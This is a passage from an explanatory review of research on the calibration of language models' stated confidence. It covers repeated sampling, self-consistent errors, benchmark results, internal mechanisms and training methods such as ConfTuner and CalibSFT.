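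The recipe requires five queries per question instead of one. It also keeps Top-K's ban on explanations, which lowers accuracy on math problems. Xiong et al. say that combining several replies makes up for this, but their tables for the combined methods don't include accuracy. A user who also wants correct answers to math problems has reason to prefer chain of thought.

Repeated sampling takes more computation with reasoning models, because every extra reply includes another long chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extra replies help. They tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, consistency and a simple combination of the two. For stated confidence, they averaged the numbers from the replies that gave the most common answer.

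| Average AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 reply | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 replies | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, 2 replies | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Consistency, 8 replies | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 replies | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 replies | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

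For GPT-3.5, consistency had been far better than a single stated number. In these models, stated confidence did better on average with the same number of replies. Law and AIME were the clearest exceptions. On law, consistency with eight replies reached 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Combining both signals over two replies did better on average than using either one over eight.

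Del and colleagues average the consistency and the stated confidence, so the stated confidence still affects the score when all the answers agree. Five identical answers at 60% confidence would score 0.80, compared with 1 under Avg-Conf. In the example with three replies of 42, the score would be 0.75, halfway between the consistency of 0.60 and the average confidence of 0.90. The researchers reported only AUROC for these methods, so their results support using two replies to rank answers but don't show that a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right.

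### Comparison with token probabilities

Repeated sampling is a way to learn about a model's answer probabilities without seeing them. Xiong et al. also tested how much a user gains from seeing token probabilities directly. They compared GPT-3's stated confidence on five datasets with three white-box scores: the probability of the whole reply, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of only the tokens that give the answer.

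The paper summarizes the result as an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for the white-box approach, and calls the gap narrow. These figures cover different tests, since the first matches the average over the two prompts, Top-K and chain of thought, and the second matches the length-adjusted score with Top-K alone. The length-adjusted score beat stated confidence by 0.605 to 0.542 with Top-K and by 0.556 to 0.503 with chain of thought.

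The gap is narrow mainly because nearly all the results were poor. Most AUROCs were between 0.5 and 0.6, and GPT-3 solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems with Top-K. A comparison on one weak model is little evidence of how the two approaches would compare on a model with more informative confidence.

The experiment shows how easily a token probability can fail as a confidence score. With chain of thought, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, including those in the explanation, so the score measured the chance of writing that particular explanation. On four of the five datasets, ECE was almost exactly equal to accuracy, which happens when the confidence is practically zero for every answer.

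### When the replies agree on a wrong answer

Sampling several times can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues called such mistakes self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and counted the error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning. In Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

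Scoring answers by how much repeated samples disagree gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 when the model repeated the same wrong answer. The lower scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers selected those errors for showing no disagreement. More worryingly, larger models still made these errors.

Ding measured how often a model's repeated answers mostly agree but are wrong. For the data, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its answers were no more accurate. The students hadn't recorded exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1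 had more agreement and equal accuracy.

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. Comparing it with one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two would also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing the weights.

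The September 2026 study tested eight models. Four are versions of Qwen3, because the study counts its two modes as separate models at both 8 and 32 billion parameters. The others are two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two non-reasoning Gemma-3 models. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for 74,944 replies in total.

Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong replies to the same problem give the same wrong answer. If four wrong replies are 36, 36, 36 and 40, three of the six possible pairs match, so the score is 0.5. A high score is bad for majority voting because the wrong votes tend to go to the same answer instead of being split among several.

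| Qwen3 model and benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 |

The score rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, by a median of 0.133. Reasoning also fixes many mistakes, so the score might have risen because the remaining errors came from problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong replies. The score rose in all nine combinations with enough such problems, by a median of 0.124. Both pairs are Qwen3 models, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is how consistently the score rose.

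Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% averaged over the ten combinations. The two effects roughly canceled out in how much voting helped. On MATH-500, voting among eight replies closed about a quarter of the gap between the accuracy of a single reply and perfect accuracy, both for the four reasoning models and for the four non-reasoning ones.

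Agreement was still a good way to rank answers. Its AUROC for the 8B model on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other four benchmarks together, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869. A user can therefore still treat disagreement among a reasoning model's replies as a warning, but agreement is less reassuring.

Votes can be weighted by confidence so that a correct minority can overrule a mistaken majority. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighting on the eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than an ordinary majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where the two differed it was right in 56.3% of cases. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, response length and hedging words, not from a percentage stated by the model,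 which Avg-Conf uses. The tests also always used eight replies, so they don't rule out that weighting could reduce the number of samples needed. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Taubenfeld and colleagues had earlier matched or beaten ordinary voting with fewer samples by weighting each one by the model's own assessment.

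## Whether newer models are still overconfident, and why

Later tests still find overconfidence, but mainly on hard questions. On easy ones, newer models often state too little confidence.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had registered their main analyses in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

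The models' overconfidence varied widely between tests. They were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*, and it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. For example, a model that states 85% confidence in every answer is overconfident on a test where it scores 60% and underconfident on one where it scores 95%. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. The LSAT result also comes from only 86 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

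### Predicting a lifespan

Michael and colleagues created a task called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare the stated confidence with that probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

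With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

| LifeEval averages | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
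| Figures that were multiples of 5 | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. The difference came from how well the models adjusted their stated confidence to difficulty, which the slope measures. A model that ignored difficulty and always stated the same confidence would have a slope of about 1, and a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053.

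The two groups also differ in size and age, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as Yoon and colleagues' paired models did. LifeEval is also an unusual test of confidence, because a model can do well by working out the odds from life tables, which it may have seen in training. On a law question, by contrast, the model has to judge whether its own answer is mistaken.

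### Who uses the whole scale

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others tested spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and recall of single words from well-known books.

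The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. This is an odd standard for a model that gets most answers right, because the Brier score from always stating the same confidence depends on accuracy. The last column below gives a fairer standard, which is the score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

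| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

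Of the five models that did worse than guessing, only Flash-Lite did much worse than if it had given the same confidence figure every time. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It did badly because it gave high figures for wrong answers, mostly on the spatial and word-recall questions. The figures near 25% aren't a fault in themselves, since the prompt defined 25 as a random guess and many of the questions allowed nothing better.

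Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher confidence. It was slightly underconfident in all four categories. Its predecessors Opus 4.1 and 4.5 had scored 0.191 and 0.149, so Anthropic's largest models improved quickly on this measure. But Flash-Lite, also among the newest models tested, was the worst calibrated.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

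Results look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts and published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives a calibration error in percentage points. This measure squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. These are some of the scores as of late November 2026, next to the error a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating 100%.

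| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Errors were above 80 when the test came out in early 2025, and much of the fall since then comes from better accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is barely lower than it would be if the model claimed certainty on every question. But accuracy doesn't fully determine the error, because another leaderboard entry has almost the same accuracy as Gemini (46.5%) and an error of only 20.

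The same Gemini model had an ECE of just 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of that difference. For Humanity's Last Exam, a question with an exact answer went to human review only if several leading models had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models had done no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed.

This filter would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. The filter removes those 80 and keeps the 20 that the model got wrong, so on the remaining questions it has 80% confidence and zero accuracy. The effect is weaker for newer models, since the filter didn't use them, but it remains if they tend to make the same mistakes as the older ones. Errors in the answer key also make models look worse, because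 confident correct answers are then marked wrong. Scale Labs now offers a revised version of the test for when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

High calibration errors on this exam are good evidence that models don't lower their confidence enough on very hard questions, but weak evidence of how overconfident they are on the questions people usually ask.

### Do models imitate people?

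Xiong et al. suggested that models state high, round figures because they imitate how people express confidence. They drew on *Navigating the Grey Area*, in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) searched The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Percentages in The Pile were most common at multiples of 5 and 10, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%.

This fits the round numbers well, but it's weaker evidence about overconfidence, because a count of percentages includes phrases like "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval". When Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in question and answer posts, only 3 expressed complete certainty, while 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". On Stack Exchange, phrases such as "I'm sure" were less than half as common in answers as in questions, while "maybe it's" and "it could be" were about twice as common in answers.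 A model that imitated people answering questions there would hedge quite a lot.

Their experiments also measured GPT-3's accuracy on trivia prompts with added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's". Accuracy averaged 40% with confident phrases and 47% with hesitant ones. This shows that the wording of a prompt affects answers, but GPT-3 wasn't stating its own confidence.

A direct test of the imitation hypothesis would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that express confidence differently, then check whether the models' stated confidence differs in the same way. An easier test is to look at base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. If models learn overconfidence from ordinary text, base models should already show it.

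*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports figures that suggest later training strongly affects stated confidence. The base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, stated average confidences between 19% and 67%, depending on the model and dataset, while the assistant versions of Qwen and Llama averaged about 88%. The comparison is rough, partly because the paper gives two very different averages for the base Llama model on MMLU, 48.5% and 18.7%. Imitation could still contribute if the example answers in later training sound confident. Michael and colleagues raise another possibility, that people rate confident replies more highly and so train models to produce them.

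### Looking inside the models

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the source of the stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate when it finishes its answer. The experiments mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was given a question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for its confidence. Because the model reads from left to right, its internal activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

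Changing that activity still changed the stated confidence. In one experiment, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a question where Gemma had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. Copying from another high-confidence question didn't produce the same drop, and neither did changing the activity at the next token.

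The line break after Gemma's answer had its largest effect in layers 21 to 25. The position where Gemma was about to write its confidence became important only around layer 30. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms an estimate as it answers, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored activity also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored only the activity at the line break, confidence partly recovered, so the model probably relies on other activity too.

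Miao and Ungar instead compared a model's stated confidence with its internal activity, using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of that activity. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 is a right angle). Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

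Two quantities can still be related when their directions are perpendicular. On a chart of height against weight, the axes are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to be heavier. The probes show that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence differently, but how closely the two agree has to be measured separately.

The relationship also depended on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a similarity of up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar therefore recommend asking for confidence in a separate run. That advice may not apply to reasoning models, because those tested by Yoon and colleagues gave better confidence figures after reasoning at length.

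The findings of these two studies are compatible, although Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a "sophisticated" self-evaluation and Miao and Ungar call it largely detached from accuracy. A model's stated confidence can match an estimate it stored after answering, while other activity in the network predicts its accuracy better. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so its estimate was informative but far from perfect. Miao and Ungar also used activity from just before the model began its reply, while Kumaran and colleagues focused on the moment after the answer. Training an accuracy probe on Gemma's activity at the line break would show whether the model stores its best available estimate or a worse one.

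In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and replaced them with the correct ones. In some cases this made the model much less inclined to state high confidence, which means it had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. They used these cases to trace the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence figures over low ones.

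They then replaced the output of the top ten components with a fixed average. On PopQA, a trivia dataset, this lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. The Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.161, about what a model with 20% accuracy would get by stating 20% every time. The intervention may therefore have lowered stated confidence to roughly the right average without better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A gentler version, which shifted the components' output instead of replacing it, had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). Zhao and colleagues didn't evaluate these changes with AUROC, so it's hard to tell how much they would help with failure prediction.

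Experiments like these require access to a model's internals, so all three studies used open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. They can show that a mechanism exists in those models and that changing it changes the stated confidence, but not that the largest commercial models work the same way. Even the two small models in *Wired for Overconfidence* differed. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, were much more important in Llama than in Qwen.

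### Training models to state better figures

Miao Xiong and Bryan Hooi, who both worked on the 2023 study, later helped develop a training method called ConfTuner (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It was meant to avoid the confidence labels that earlier methods needed, such as the success rates Lin and colleagues used for arithmetic. The training requires only a record of whether each answer is right.

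After the model has answered, it assigns a probability to each figure it could write, from 0 to 100. ConfTuner penalizes it by the average squared error of those figures:

$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of writing the figure $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50". The penalty is 0.586 if the answer is wrong and 0.106 if it's right. If answers of this kind are right 70% of the time, always writing "70" gives the lowest average penalty, so the model has an incentive to state its true chance of being right.

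Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the averages over four datasets that the models weren't trained on.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | ECE on the other datasets | AUROC on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
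| Qwen2.5 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The gains carried over to new kinds of questions, and both measures improved, so the training did more than lower every confidence score. It needed only 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors. But Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, and an AUROC of about 0.66 means that many wrong answers still get higher confidence than correct ones.

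The trained Llama model could also rate confidence in answers from GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders can't change. The Llama model's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings, and an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595.

Developers can add a confidence reward when they train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and learns from their scores. One such method gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. This weakens the approach, because a model can't learn much about confidence levels it almost never states.

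The mathematics makes this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states figure $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all figures. The training signal for figure $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the score that the network gives that figure before converting scores to probabilities. If a model states 40% in one reply out of a thousand, the signal in favor of 40% is tiny, however much better that figure would be. ConfTuner's penalty has the same property, although it considers all the figures at once instead of waiting for the model to try them. This might be one reason why Qwen improved so little on HotpotQA.

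When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the confidence reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had learned to shift between a few confidence values it used often, which corrected only its average confidence. The hard-easy effect also remained. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use more of the confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then select equal numbers of replies for each target, so that low targets are no longer rare. The model learns confidence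 from all the selected replies but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage lowered calibration error and improved the ranking of answers for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.
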